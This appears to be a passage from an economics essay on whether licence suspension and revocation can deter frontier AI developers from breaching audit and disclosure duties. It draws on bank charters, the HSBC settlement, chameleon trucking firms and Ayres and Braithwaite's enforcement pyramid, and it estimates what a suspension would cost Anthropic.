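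A firm that loses its licence forfeits only the spending it cannot recover by selling or renting out its assets, and Klein and Leffler count only those costs. A developer could not get a refund for a training run, but it could probably rent its computing capacity to a rival. It might also sell its models and move its staff to a company that still had a licence. Its owners would then lose less than the regulator intended.

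Concern for its reputation deters a firm only from misconduct that customers would care about and eventually learn of. A business that uses a chatbot to answer emails may not mind that the developer hid a laboratory incident, since the emails still get answered. A regulator that can suspend or withdraw the developer's licence can take away the future profits from such customers even if none of them would have left.

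### The evidence from bank charters

A bank charter is a licence to operate as a bank, and its value comes from the profits it lets the bank earn. *Sources of Bank Charter Values* explains that charters can have value if banks do something that other financial firms do not, and if entry into banking is limited.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, asked why American deposit insurance seemed to work well for most of its first fifty years and ran into major problems only in the early 1980s, even though the insurer charged every bank the same rate, however risky its business. A bank could make dangerous loans, keep the profit if they succeeded and leave the insurer to repay depositors if they failed. Keeley argued that growing competition had reduced the value of bank charters, so owners who had once avoided risk to protect a profitable charter had less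 reason to do so.

To test this, Keeley used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. He measured charter value as the ratio of the market value of a bank's assets to their value in its accounts. Banks with a higher ratio held more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. They also paid less interest on large, uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them less likely to fail.

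This supports the idea of a licence as a bond but does not prove it. Bad management may both lower a bank's market value and lead it to take large risks, and later studies of charter value and risk have had mixed results. Banks also differ from AI developers because an insolvent bank normally loses its charter as a direct result of insolvency, whereas a developer that conceals an incident loses its licence only if someone discovers the breach and the regulator decides to act. Keeley's results are therefore better evidence about L than about the rest of the compliance condition.

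If the mechanism does carry over, competition among AI developers weakens licence sanctions, because companies that sell similar models and undercut each other's prices have less profit to forfeit. A licensing system that keeps newcomers out would raise those profits and so make losing a licence a stronger threat, but customers would pay higher prices. Competition also strengthens the sanctions in one way, because a suspended developer loses more customers when they can easily switch to good alternatives.

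### Fines that a firm cannot pay

A fine cannot take more than a firm owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that a firm will therefore take too little care when it could cause more harm than it can pay for. A start-up with $20 million that could cause a $500 million accident will treat the accident as a $20 million loss. Raising the fine from $20 million to $500 million changes nothing, because either amount would bankrupt the firm.

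If investors expect the start-up's future profits to be worth $2 billion, revocation could cost it a hundred times as much as the largest fine it could pay. But a start-up that is about to run out of money and has no prospects loses little if its licence is revoked. It may take a gamble that a successful rival would refuse, and neither a fine nor revocation would stop it.

The penalty from revocation is also limited, because shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, and an AI catastrophe could cost the public far more than any developer is worth. For the largest developers, though, the statute currently caps fines far below what they could pay. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $131.8 billion, enough to pay a $1 million fine more than a hundred thousand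 times.

### What a suspension would cost Anthropic

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, so its finances are public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, or about $222 million a day and $154,000 a minute. A $3 million fine, the highest figure that published summaries give for New York's law, equals about 19 minutes of revenue.

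The European maximum is larger, but it is based on turnover in the previous financial year, which makes it a weak penalty for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. A 3 per cent fine imposed in 2026 could therefore not exceed about $138 million, an amount the company was taking in every 15 hours by the end of October.

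A day with all its models offline would cost Anthropic up to $222 million in revenue. The lost profit would be smaller if the company could also stop paying for computing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that in the third quarter Anthropic earned $1.70 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing, so computing used about 59 cents of each dollar of revenue. If all of this spending stopped during the suspension, the day would cost about $91 million in profit.

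Little of Anthropic's spending would stop during a suspension. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that customers mostly pay according to use, while many of the company's infrastructure costs are fixed. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $252 billion for computing whether or not it uses the capacity. A short suspension would therefore cost Anthropic nearly all the revenue it would have earned in that time, less any gain from using the idle chips for research and any purchases that customers postponed.

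Annual revenue is a poor measure of what a firm loses when its licence is revoked. The Tech Portal reports an operating loss of $567 million on third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, so the company had no current operating profit to lose. Its value lay in the profits that investors expected later. At the offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, including shares it might still have to issue. Subtracting its cash, which a regulator would not take, leaves nearly $1.4 trillion.

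This estimate is rough and unstable. On the first day of trading alone, the shares opened at $111.50 and fell to about $99 (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The company also warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026). The estimate assumes that revocation would end the whole business, although a licence from one country covers only activity in that country.

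### Customers who do not come back

Even a temporary suspension can lose a firm customers for good. A business that has built its software around one model will move to a competitor if the model becomes unavailable, and may not want to pay to move back. Ten days offline would cost Anthropic about $2.2 billion in revenue. If customers accounting for 5 per cent of its sales then left permanently, it would lose another $4 billion a year. The danger is greater because sales are concentrated. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss*, about 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million over twelve months, and the company warned that it relied heavily on a relatively small number of customers and sales channels.

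Events in 2026 suggest that a short, partial suspension need not drive most customers away. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that complying meant disabling both for everyone, but that its other models stayed available. Anthropic's revenue in the following quarter was 47 per cent higher than in the quarter of the order. It might have grown faster without the suspension, but thezvi attributes the slower growth mainly to disappointing models and stronger competition.

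Investors did not abandon the company either. After the order, the forecaster FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would set a price for its shares by late May 2027 from about 88 to 78 per cent. It expected any delay to come more from extra work on investor disclosures than from weaker demand. Anthropic listed six months before the May date.

The one clear case of a large customer leaving is the Department of War, which had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported in June. But the department had been in open conflict with the company for months, so its departure is a poor guide to what a bank or a software firm would do. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus listed lost revenue and lasting damage to its reputation among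 the risks of government action. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so the warning shows that Anthropic considered the loss possible, but not how large a loss it expected.

### What a developer gains by not complying

The other side of the compliance condition is G, the gain from breach. Avoiding the auditor's fee is probably the smallest part of it. Even if an audit cost $20 million, Anthropic would earn that in a little over two hours. Staff time and delay would cost more, particularly if the auditor needed engineers who were preparing a launch.

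Disclosure can be more expensive. An incident report may alarm customers, help people who want to sue, or show competitors how a model works. It may also move a listed company's share price. A 1 per cent fall would take about $15 billion off Anthropic's value. The Korea Times puts the combined stake of its seven co-founders at nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so the same fall would cost them about $1.5 billion. Keeping reports confidential, as California does, removes some of this cost. The founders' stake also gives them a strong reason to avoid revocation.

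The largest gain from skipping an audit is likely to be time. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that, according to the company's prospectus, its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10 per cent, and skipping an audit would let the company release it three weeks earlier. Those three weeks would bring in an extra $466 million. If computing costs took the same share of that revenue as they did in the third quarter, the company would keep about $190 million after paying them.

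The table compares this gain with several sanctions. The last column shows the combined probability of detection and punishment (D × S) at which the expected loss equals the gain.

| Sanction | Loss to the developer | D × S needed to offset a gain of $190 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine of $3 million | $3 million | Cannot offset it |
| All models offline for one day | Up to $222 million | 86 per cent |
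| All models offline for 30 days | Up to $6.7 billion | 3 per cent |
| Revocation | About $1.4 trillion | 0.014 per cent, or about 1 in 7,000 |

A leading developer would lose so much from revocation that even a remote chance of it should outweigh an ordinary commercial gain. If it still breaks the rules, it probably believes that nobody will find out or that the regulator will never revoke its licence.

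A race between developers could change this calculation, because a lead may be worth much more than a few weeks of sales. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core plan is to use its models to build better models, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If its managers thought that three weeks' lead would raise their chance of winning a $1.4 trillion prize by one percentage point, G would be $14 billion. Thirty days offline would not deter them even if they were certain to be caught and punished, and revocation would work only if D × S were above 1 per cent.

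A duty that binds every developer removes one motive for breach, the fear of falling behind. A company can accept a three-week audit more easily if its rivals must wait as well. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. But a company that wants to get ahead gains just as much, and perhaps more, by cheating when its rivals comply. The duty also loses much of its effect if developers suspect each other of evading it.

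### Where the sanction does not reach

These estimates of L assume that a suspension stops the activities that matter most to the developer. If the licence covers only sales to the public, a suspended company can still use its models internally and move the chips that served customers to research. Anthropic's cash would cover the $69.8 billion of computing and other commitments that The Tech Portal lists as due within twelve months, so it could keep its laboratories running for some time without any sales. A developer that expects most of its future profit to come from models it has not yet built might even find such a suspension tolerable.

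Developers that publish their models' weights are also less exposed, because a company that gives its model away and earns its money from advertising or phones has little revenue from the model to lose. The threat of losing a licence can still influence such a company before it releases its next model, especially if a breach would also end its permission to train models or offer other AI services. But the regulator cannot control weights the company has already published.

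For a developer based abroad, L is only what it earns in the country that issues the licence, unless the sanction damages its business elsewhere. A company that makes 4 per cent of its sales in a country risks roughly that share of its total business. It may prefer to leave the market if an audit would reveal valuable secrets. The regulator can take nothing from a foreign developer that only publishes weights and has no office or paying customers in the country.

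Domestic developers are also affected if foreign rivals can release models without an audit, because they lose part of their lead by complying and have more to gain from evading the duty. The problem is smaller in large markets because few leading developers can do without them. A small country acting alone would have much less power over the same companies.

### When every breach costs the licence

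If a legislature relied on the size of L and revoked the licence for any breach at all, the penalty would give firms no reason to prefer a minor breach to a serious one. The economist George Stigler made the general point in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). If the penalty for stealing five dollars is as severe as the penalty for stealing five thousand, a thief has no reason to take only five. A penalty must therefore discourage people from committing a worse offence as well as from offending at all, which economists call marginal deterrence.

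Suppose an AI developer has sent its regulator a misleading summary of one safety test. It could now also fabricate the rest of its audit and save $50 million. If the regulator would revoke its licence for the misleading summary alone, the fabrication adds $50 million to the gain and nothing to the penalty. If the regulator would only fine it $5 million for the summary, the developer would risk losing its licence by fabricating the rest.

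In practice, the expected penalty can still increase with the size of the breach, even when the law prescribes revocation for every breach. A larger fraud usually involves more people and leaves more evidence, so D tends to rise. Regulators are also more willing to revoke a licence for a serious offence than for a late form, so S rises too. But a regulator with no other penalty will probably let small breaches go unpunished, and developers will learn that they can ignore the smaller duties.

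In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (1994), Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png model an authority that monitors all offences at the same rate but can punish them differently. They found that for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that the authority should leave some very minor acts unpunished. This keeps the heaviest penalties for the most harmful acts.

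One AI incident can lead to a series of reporting violations. A developer may first miss a deadline, then describe the incident inaccurately, then delete the logs that would show the description was wrong. To deter each further violation, the regulator needs the developer to have something left to lose. Permanent revocation removes this deterrent, because a company that will never get its licence back has no licensed profits left to protect. If the company can instead end a suspension by handing over its logs or admitting an auditor, it has a reason to do so.

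## Whether a regulator will carry out the threat

A leading AI developer could lose more than a trillion dollars if a regulator revoked its licence, but it can disregard that loss if it is sure that no regulator would revoke it. The chance that a regulator will carry out the threat, S in the compliance condition, depends largely on how much the sanction would harm everyone else.

### A game in two moves

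The developer in the first worked example holds a licence worth $3 billion and could save $50 million by skipping an audit. We assume for now that the regulator is certain to find out if it does. The developer first chooses whether to comply or skip the audit. If it skips, the regulator either revokes its licence or tolerates the breach.

Suppose tolerating the breach costs the public $300 million, because an unaudited model is more likely to cause accidents. Revocation prevents those accidents but interrupts services and puts people out of work, at a net cost to the public of $2 billion.

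| Outcome | Developer | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer complies | No change | No change |
| The developer breaches and the regulator tolerates it | Gains $50 million | Loses $300 million |
| The developer breaches and the regulator revokes its licence | Loses $2.95 billion | Loses $2 billion |

Game theorists solve such a problem by working backwards from the last move. Once the developer has skipped the audit, a regulator that cares about the public will tolerate the breach, because it would rather accept a loss of $300 million than one of $2 billion. The developer can predict this, so it skips the audit and keeps the $50 million.

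The public would be better off if the regulator could commit in advance to revoking the licence of a developer that breaches its duties. The developer would then comply, so the regulator would never have to revoke the licence and the public would lose nothing. But the policy that is best before a breach is no longer the best one afterwards, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

The threat becomes credible if revoking the licence costs less or tolerating the breach costs more. If customers could move to rival models within days, revocation might cost the public only $200 million, and the regulator would go through with it. The regulator would also revoke the licence if the unaudited model were so dangerous that leaving it in use would cost more than $2 billion. A late report or missed audit seldom does that much visible harm, so a threat to revoke a licence for breaking information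 duties alone is hard to believe.

Developers don't know exactly how a regulator weighs these consequences. If the developer in this case thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that the regulator considers revocation the less harmful option, S is 0.02, as in the original example.

### Repetition, reputation and fixed rules

A regulator that expects more cases has a further reason to revoke. In the example, revocation costs the public $1.7 billion more than toleration. Suppose that toleration would lead three other developers to each commit a similar breach every year, and that revocation would deter them. Leaving aside what the first developer does later, revocation would save $900 million a year and recover its extra cost in just under two years. If it deterred only one other developer, recovering that cost would take nearly six years. An agency head who counted only the costs and savings within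 a four-year term would revoke in the first case and tolerate the breach in the second.

Making an example of a firm therefore works best in an industry with many licensees, none of which is hard to replace. The economist Reinhard Selten showed in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978) that it may fail even when the situation repeats many times. He imagined a chain with branches in twenty towns that faces one possible competitor in each, one after another. The chain could start a ruinous price war in the first town to deter the later competitors. But in the twentieth town it has no one left to deter, so it will share the market there. A price war in the nineteenth would therefore achieve nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

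*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows that if competitors see even a small chance that a chain store prefers to fight them, a chain that would rather share the market will fight early on to keep them unsure of its preference. The same reasoning makes a regulator's first few cases the most valuable. The authorities that enforce the new AI laws are at this stage, and developers will learn more from their first decisions than from later ones.

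One episode suggests that AI developers learn from each other's treatment. On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the US government's order against Anthropic, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. A general release followed the government's approval in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, interprets the order as an implicit threat to every other developer. The timing is consistent with that interpretation, but OpenAI might have agreed to the request even without the order.

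A legislature can also make revocation compulsory. S is then 1, and the developer in the example complies. The rule's weakness is that somebody still has to decide whether a breach has occurred. An inspector who knows that a finding of "serious breach" will close a major employer may record a minor one, and a prosecutor may choose a charge that doesn't trigger the rule.

### Safety for firms that comply

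Thomas Schelling, who studied military deterrence, pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat must come with an assurance that compliance will prevent the punishment. A guard's threat to shoot an intruder who takes another step will stop the intruder only if he believes he won't be shot for standing still. Likewise, a developer that expects to lose its licence whatever it does has no reason to pay for an audit.

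The compliance condition can include this. Let E be the chance that a developer loses its licence even though it complied, and let D × S be the chance that it loses the licence if it breaches. Compliance then has an expected cost of E × L, and the condition becomes

(D × S − E) × L > G.

In this example, the licence is worth the same $3 billion and skipping the audit saves the same $50 million. If D × S is 3 per cent and compliant developers never lose their licences, a breach has an expected cost of $90 million, so the developer complies. If compliant developers instead have a 2 per cent chance of losing their licences, a breach raises the risk by only one percentage point. The expected cost is then $30 million, so the developer skips the audit. If E is as high as D × S, the developer has no reason to comply, however valuable its licence is.

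Politics is one source of this risk. When the Trump administration issued the June order, it had been fighting Anthropic since February 2026, according to the Center for American Progress. The think tank accepts that the order may have been legitimate but fears that officials could use such powers to punish companies they dislike. It also reports that the administration completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in August and declined to publish it. Keeping the framework secret weakens assurance even if officials act in good faith, because outsiders cannot check whether a restricted developer broke its terms.

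Very large penalties can also push innocent firms to settle. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, a study of how to punish corporations, gives the example of a company facing a $30 million claim that has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. Its expected loss is $3 million, so it would sensibly pay $2.5 million to settle. In 1978 the US government charged makers of cardboard boxes with fixing prices, and most of them settled the private lawsuits that followed, for an estimated $310 million in total. Two of the largest fought the criminal charges and were acquitted. An AI developer that had complied with its duties might likewise accept conditions it did not deserve rather than risk a hearing on its licence.

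### When a penalty hurts too many others

Coffee called the limit that a company's wealth places on fines the "deterrence trap". If a company worth $10 million could gain $1 million from an offence with an 8 per cent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $12.5 million to deter it, which is more than the company has. Revocation largely avoids this limit, but it worsens the next problem Coffee described.

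He called this problem overspill. A heavy fine hurts shareholders first, then lenders, whose loans become riskier. Workers lose their jobs if the company cuts costs, and customers pay higher prices if it has little competition. Judges and officials foresee this and hold back. In a case over price-fixing among American makers of electrical equipment in the 1950s, the average fine per company was $16,550. Between 1967 and 1970, when the maximum for such offences was only $50,000 per count, the Justice Department asked for it in less than a third of the cases it won.

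Companies can encourage this reluctance. Coffee describes how a company facing a large fine might warn politicians, unions and community leaders that its plants may have to close, and how letters, calls and newspaper editorials would then flood the court. In one 1979 case, the Federal Trade Commission obtained an injunction to prevent an outcome but later accepted it, mainly because a company had closed a plant and laid off 1,500 workers.

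A company may also have something the regulator urgently needs. After several infants strangled in cribs made by Bassett Furniture, the Consumer Product Safety Commission could have sought a $1 million penalty. It settled for $175,000 because the company agreed to advertise the defect and give owners a free repair kit, and a lawsuit would have delayed both. An AI developer could bargain similarly after an incident, since the regulator would need its logs and engineers to find out what the model had done.

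Coffee's solution was to make the company pay in newly issued shares, which a fund for crime victims could sell. Existing shareholders would bear the loss, while the company would keep its cash and wouldn't need to close plants. At Anthropic's offer price, a penalty of shares worth 1 per cent of the company would have been about $15 billion, and the company could have kept every model online. Such a sanction doesn't stop a dangerous activity, but a regulator would find it much easier to impose than revocation.

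### HSBC and the bank charter

In 2012 the US Department of Justice had to decide how to deal with HSBC, a British bank with a large American subsidiary. HSBC admitted that weak controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through the subsidiary, and that it had allowed about $660 million in payments that American sanctions prohibited. The House Financial Services Committee's *Too Big to Jail* (2016) reconstructs the decision from internal Treasury emails.

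On 4 September the head of the Justice Department's money-laundering section told other agencies that the department was considering seeking a guilty plea. Six days later George Osborne, the British finance minister, told the chairman of the Federal Reserve in a letter that prosecuting such an important bank could spread financial instability.

On 11 September the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, said that if HSBC pleaded guilty, the Comptroller would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking the bank's American charter. The office could not rule one out. Officials from Britain's financial regulator replied that even the threat of revocation could cause "a global financial disaster". They asked for urgent talks with senior Justice Department officials, but did not argue outright against prosecution.

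In November the Justice Department made HSBC a supposedly final offer of a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but don't pursue them if the company meets certain conditions. HSBC negotiated for another month before signing in December and agreeing to pay about $1.92 billion. Under the first draft, an executive with a failing compliance score would have lost their whole bonus. The final version covered only senior executives and said they could lose the bonus if they failed. HSBC's share price rose on the day the agreement became public.

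The report warrants some caution because the committee's Republican staff wrote it about a Democratic administration, the committee never formally adopted it, and the Justice Department did not hand over records of its own deliberations. Attorney General Eric Holder told senators in March 2013 that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute. Two months later he said that critics had misconstrued him, and another senior official testified that harm to third parties never decides such cases. In Gulf News' *Some banks are too big even for US Justice Department*, Mary Kreiner Ramirez, a law professor and former federal prosecutor, said that Holder seemed to have paid more attention to the British regulator than to American agencies. The emails show that officials took the danger seriously and delayed their decision so that they could study it, but they do not prove that it was the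 only reason for the outcome.

A guilty plea would only have required an official to consider a hearing on closing HSBC's American bank, yet the remote possibility of closure became an argument against a conviction. Attaching a licence sanction to a lesser penalty can therefore make that penalty harder to impose. A law that revoked an AI developer's licence after any proven concealment might lead officials to settle cases without proving concealment.

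Prosecutors sometimes charge a large company, as they did in 2002 with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which did not survive, so a large company can't be certain that its importance will protect it. But HSBC's regulators were not confident that they could revoke its charter without damaging the financial system, and the bank's lawyers could be expected to know that.

### Small firms that return under new names

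A regulator can close a small trucking company without causing a crisis, so S should be high. But the United States has so many of them that the regulator struggles to watch them all. News21, a student journalism project, reported in about 2010 that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration audited fewer than 4 per cent of carriers a year. At that rate, a company could expect an audit less than once every 25 years.

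Some companies also avoid the effect of a sanction by re-registering under a new name. GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), a study by the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, calls them chameleon carriers. GAO searched for new applicants whose registration details matched those of an earlier company with a reason to change its identity, such as a record of safety violations. It found 759 such applicants in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010.

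These are suspected cases, since proving each one would have required an investigation. FreightWaves' *Data helping insurers, government crack down on chameleon trucking companies* reports that the agency received 65,631 applications in 2010, about 1.7 per cent of them from suspected chameleons, a slightly higher share than in earlier years. The rise in their number therefore seems to be due mainly to a rise in applications.

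GAO found that 18 per cent of suspected chameleon carriers were involved in severe crashes, compared with 6 per cent of other new applicants. Truckinginfo's *FMCSA Urged to Step Up Effort Against Reincarnated Carriers* gives GAO's count of 217 deaths and 3,561 injuries in crashes involving suspected chameleons between 2005 and 2010. A company that will reopen under another name faces only a short interruption and some paperwork, so L is tiny even when the regulator closes it without hesitation.

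At the time, the agency checked only bus companies and household movers for former identities, and these made up 2 per cent of applicants. When it suspected a carrier, it had to gather evidence for both a state and a federal legal standard, because an earlier ruling had left unclear which applied. The maximum fines were low, and the agency could not stop a carrier from obtaining several registration numbers.

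Better use of data solved part of the problem. The agency began testing a matching method like GAO's in 2013 and extended its checks to all new applicants in 2016. An AI regulator could similarly look for shared owners, staff, computing contracts and model weights. A company that trains the largest models would find it hard to hide behind a new name because it needs so many chips and well-known researchers, but a small company that adapts someone else's published model could do so easily.

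### When many firms break the rules together

Small firms can also be hard to close if they all get into trouble at once. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) shows how this could happen in a model of two banks. If one fails, the other can buy it and keep its business running. If both fail, the only buyers are outsiders, who would run the banks less well, and the government may find a bailout cheaper. The banks foresee this and make similar investments to increase the chance that any failure will involve them both.

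When one bank is larger than the other, the small bank has the stronger reason to imitate. The large bank could buy the small one if it failed, but the small bank usually couldn't afford to buy the large one, so the small bank gains less from surviving alone. Earlier research found that American regional banks had followed 24 large banks in lending to poorer countries before the debt crisis of 1982 to 1984. The smaller banks may also have trusted the larger banks' judgement.

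The model is about insolvency, but the same problem can arise with misconduct. Suppose four AI developers offer similar models, and revoking one licence would cost the public $200 million because customers could move to the other three. If only one developer skips its audit, and this would cost the public $300 million, the regulator will revoke its licence. If all four skip their audits, tolerating the breaches would cost $1.2 billion, but revoking every licence might cost $10 billion because customers would have nowhere to go. The regulator then has a reason to tolerate the breaches, so a developer is less likely to lose its licence for skipping an audit if its rivals skip theirs too.

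The regulator could still revoke one licence and spare the rest. A one-in-four chance of losing $3 billion easily outweighs a saving of $50 million, so this should deter all four developers. But the company it picked would go to court over being singled out. The regulator would have a stronger defence if it had announced beforehand that it would start with the most serious breach, which would also give every developer a reason to keep its own breaches less serious than the others'.

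### Notice, correction and court delays

Even a determined regulator usually has to move slowly. Under section 558(c) of Title 5 of the US Code, a federal agency that wants to suspend or revoke a licence must first give the holder written notice of the facts that may justify doing so and a chance to show that it complies or to start complying. The requirement does not apply to wilful breaches, or where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. A holder that applies in time to renew a licence for a continuing activity keeps the old licence until the agency decides on the application.

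These rules would apply to a future federal AI licence unless Congress provided otherwise. They could leave a first breach almost unpunished. A developer might launch a model without its audit, wait for the notice, complete the audit and keep the revenue from the early launch. The protection does not cover deliberate breaches, but the regulator would have to prove intent, and the developer would probably claim to have misunderstood an unclear rule.

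The developer can then ask a court to suspend the regulator's decision while it hears the case. American courts consider whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and how delay would affect others and the public. Financial loss doesn't normally count as irreparable harm, but the federal appeals court in Washington held in *Wisconsin Gas Co. v. FERC* (1985) that it can if it threatens the existence of the business. A company can therefore make a stronger case for delaying a revocation than for delaying a fine, and can add that its customers would suffer too.

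Delay is especially useful to a company in a fast-moving industry. If a developer discounts future profits at 50 per cent a year, a two-year delay reduces a $3 billion loss to about $1.3 billion in today's terms. The developer might also win the case, or release two more generations of models before losing it.

Legal protection also helps deterrence, because it lowers a compliant firm's risk of losing its licence. It weakens the threat overall only if it lowers that risk more for firms in breach than for compliant ones. In the earlier example with a 2 per cent risk for compliant developers, D × S was 3 per cent and the developer skipped its audit. Suppose that hearings and appeals lowered D × S to 2.5 per cent but cut the risk to compliant developers to 0.5 per cent. A breach would then add two percentage points to the risk of losing the licence, or $60 million, and the developer would comply.

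### Regulators that depend on the companies they license

George Stigler, who made the case for graded penalties, also gave the best-known account of how regulators come to serve the industries they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. He argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry has much more at stake in its own regulation than an ordinary voter does, and so puts more money and effort into shaping it.

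An AI regulator would be exposed to capture because it would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it licensed. Some of these experts would expect to go back, and might hesitate to revoke a future employer's licence. Long terms of office and restrictions on returning to industry would help, although they would also make recruitment harder.

Governments are also customers of AI developers. If a ministry uses a developer's model to process benefits or analyse intelligence, suspending the developer's licence would interrupt the ministry's work, and the minister would probably object. This dependence can shrink, as it did when the US Department of War moved most of its AI work off Anthropic's models, although a long dispute had given the department time and a motive to switch. A government that always kept a second supplier ready could suspend the first more easily.

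National rivalry makes the threat even harder to carry out. A president who has promised to lead the world in AI will hesitate to stop one of the country's best laboratories over a missing report, especially if Chinese developers are close behind. A foreign regulator would face a different difficulty, because the US government might defend an American developer against the EU, much as the British government defended HSBC against US authorities.

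### The size of the frontier AI industry

A few large firms currently develop frontier AI. The Center for American Progress puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead among American developers, and says Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also building frontier models. Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A regulator can easily keep track of so few companies, but revoking one licence would deter few others and cause large collateral harm.

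Suspending an AI developer's licence would probably do less harm than suspending a large bank's. When a large bank fails, its unpaid debts can bring down other banks. Suspending an AI developer would hurt its customers and suppliers, but its rivals would gain business. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters could switch to another in an afternoon, but a hospital that has built a model into its records system would have to test the replacement first, which could take months.

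Rivals would also need enough computing capacity for the new customers, and none is likely to keep enough idle to serve all of Anthropic's customers. However, the suspended developer's chips would be unused, so a regulator could reduce the disruption by arranging for rivals to rent them. This would resemble the sale of a failed bank to a healthy one.

The threat of revocation might deter the largest developers even if S were very low. In the previous section's example of Anthropic's three-week head start, if the regulator had a 50% chance of detecting the breach, an S of about 1 in 3,700 would be enough to make it unprofitable.

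Relying on such a small probability would be unwise, because nobody can distinguish 1 in 3,700 from zero in an industry with a handful of companies. A developer that has studied the HSBC case may assume the probability is zero. Coffee also cites experiments in which business people took greater risks when deciding in small groups than when deciding alone. He thought that groups might be more optimistic about overcoming difficulties. This evidence is weak, because psychologists already knew by then that groups can also become more cautious than their members. Even so, an executive team that already wants to launch may well persuade itself that the regulator will not act.

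A regulator is more likely to carry out the threat when the sanction is narrower or the company is smaller. It could suspend one of a developer's models and leave the others available, or cap the developer's sales. It could also revoke the licence of a start-up with few customers, though leading developers would learn little from this about how the regulator would treat them.

The industry may not stay so concentrated. A law-firm article on the legal news site Mondaq (2026) reports that only a handful of models exceed the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many will come from the same few companies, so the number of developers should grow more slowly. The increase will still strain auditors and inspectors. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from January 2028, when there may be several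 times as many models to examine as now. Newcomers would make each developer easier to replace, and so easier to suspend, but a regulator with the same staff would notice fewer of their breaches.

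## Partial sanctions and arrangements that keep services running

In the first worked example, a developer could save $50 million by skipping an audit. It ignored the threat to its $3 billion licence because it thought the regulator would revoke the licence in only one detected case in fifty. Suppose the regulator could instead suspend the developer's newest model for a few weeks. This would cost the developer $300 million, and the regulator would do so in half the cases it detected. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 × $300 million, or $75 million, so the developer does the audit.

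The suspension costs the developer a tenth as much as revocation, but the regulator is 25 times as likely to impose it. A smaller sanction deters better only if the probability that the regulator imposes it rises by a larger factor than the developer's loss falls. It must also be large enough. With an even chance of detection, a sanction that cost the developer less than $100 million would fail to deter it even if the regulator imposed it every time.

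The regulator is more willing to impose the smaller sanction because it hurts fewer people. In the same example, tolerating the breach costs the public $300 million and revocation costs it $2 billion. If a short suspension of one model would cost the public $250 million, a regulator that cares about the public would choose to suspend. But suspension is only $50 million better than tolerating the breach, so a developer that doesn't know exactly how the regulator weighs the harms might reasonably put the chance of suspension at one half.

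### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that a regulator needs a range of sanctions, which they drew as a pyramid. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review responsive regulation* (2020) describes the levels. At the base, officials explain the purpose of a rule and try to persuade the firm to follow it. If persuasion fails, they send warning letters or impose civil penalties. Criminal penalties and licence revocation are at the top. When a firm starts to cooperate, the regulator becomes lenient again.

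Ayres and Braithwaite recommended starting with persuasion because firms break rules for different reasons. In his fieldwork on nursing homes, Braithwaite met managers who cared mainly about their residents, others who cared mainly about money, and many who cared about both. Punishing a well-meaning manager breeds resentment, and a manager who only wants profit will exploit a regulator that never does more than persuade. A regulator that begins gently and gets tougher only with those who don't respond doesn't have to guess which kind of manager it is dealing with. Starting with persuasion also saves money, since inspectors who prosecute every breach have little time left for inspections.

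Regulatory Frontlines notes that persuasion is likely to work only as long as the regulator can escalate to the hardest sanction and is willing to use it. A pyramid of sanctions therefore still needs a credible top, but each threat is easier to believe because the developer has to believe only that the next step will follow, such as a fine after an ignored warning or a short suspension after an ignored fine.

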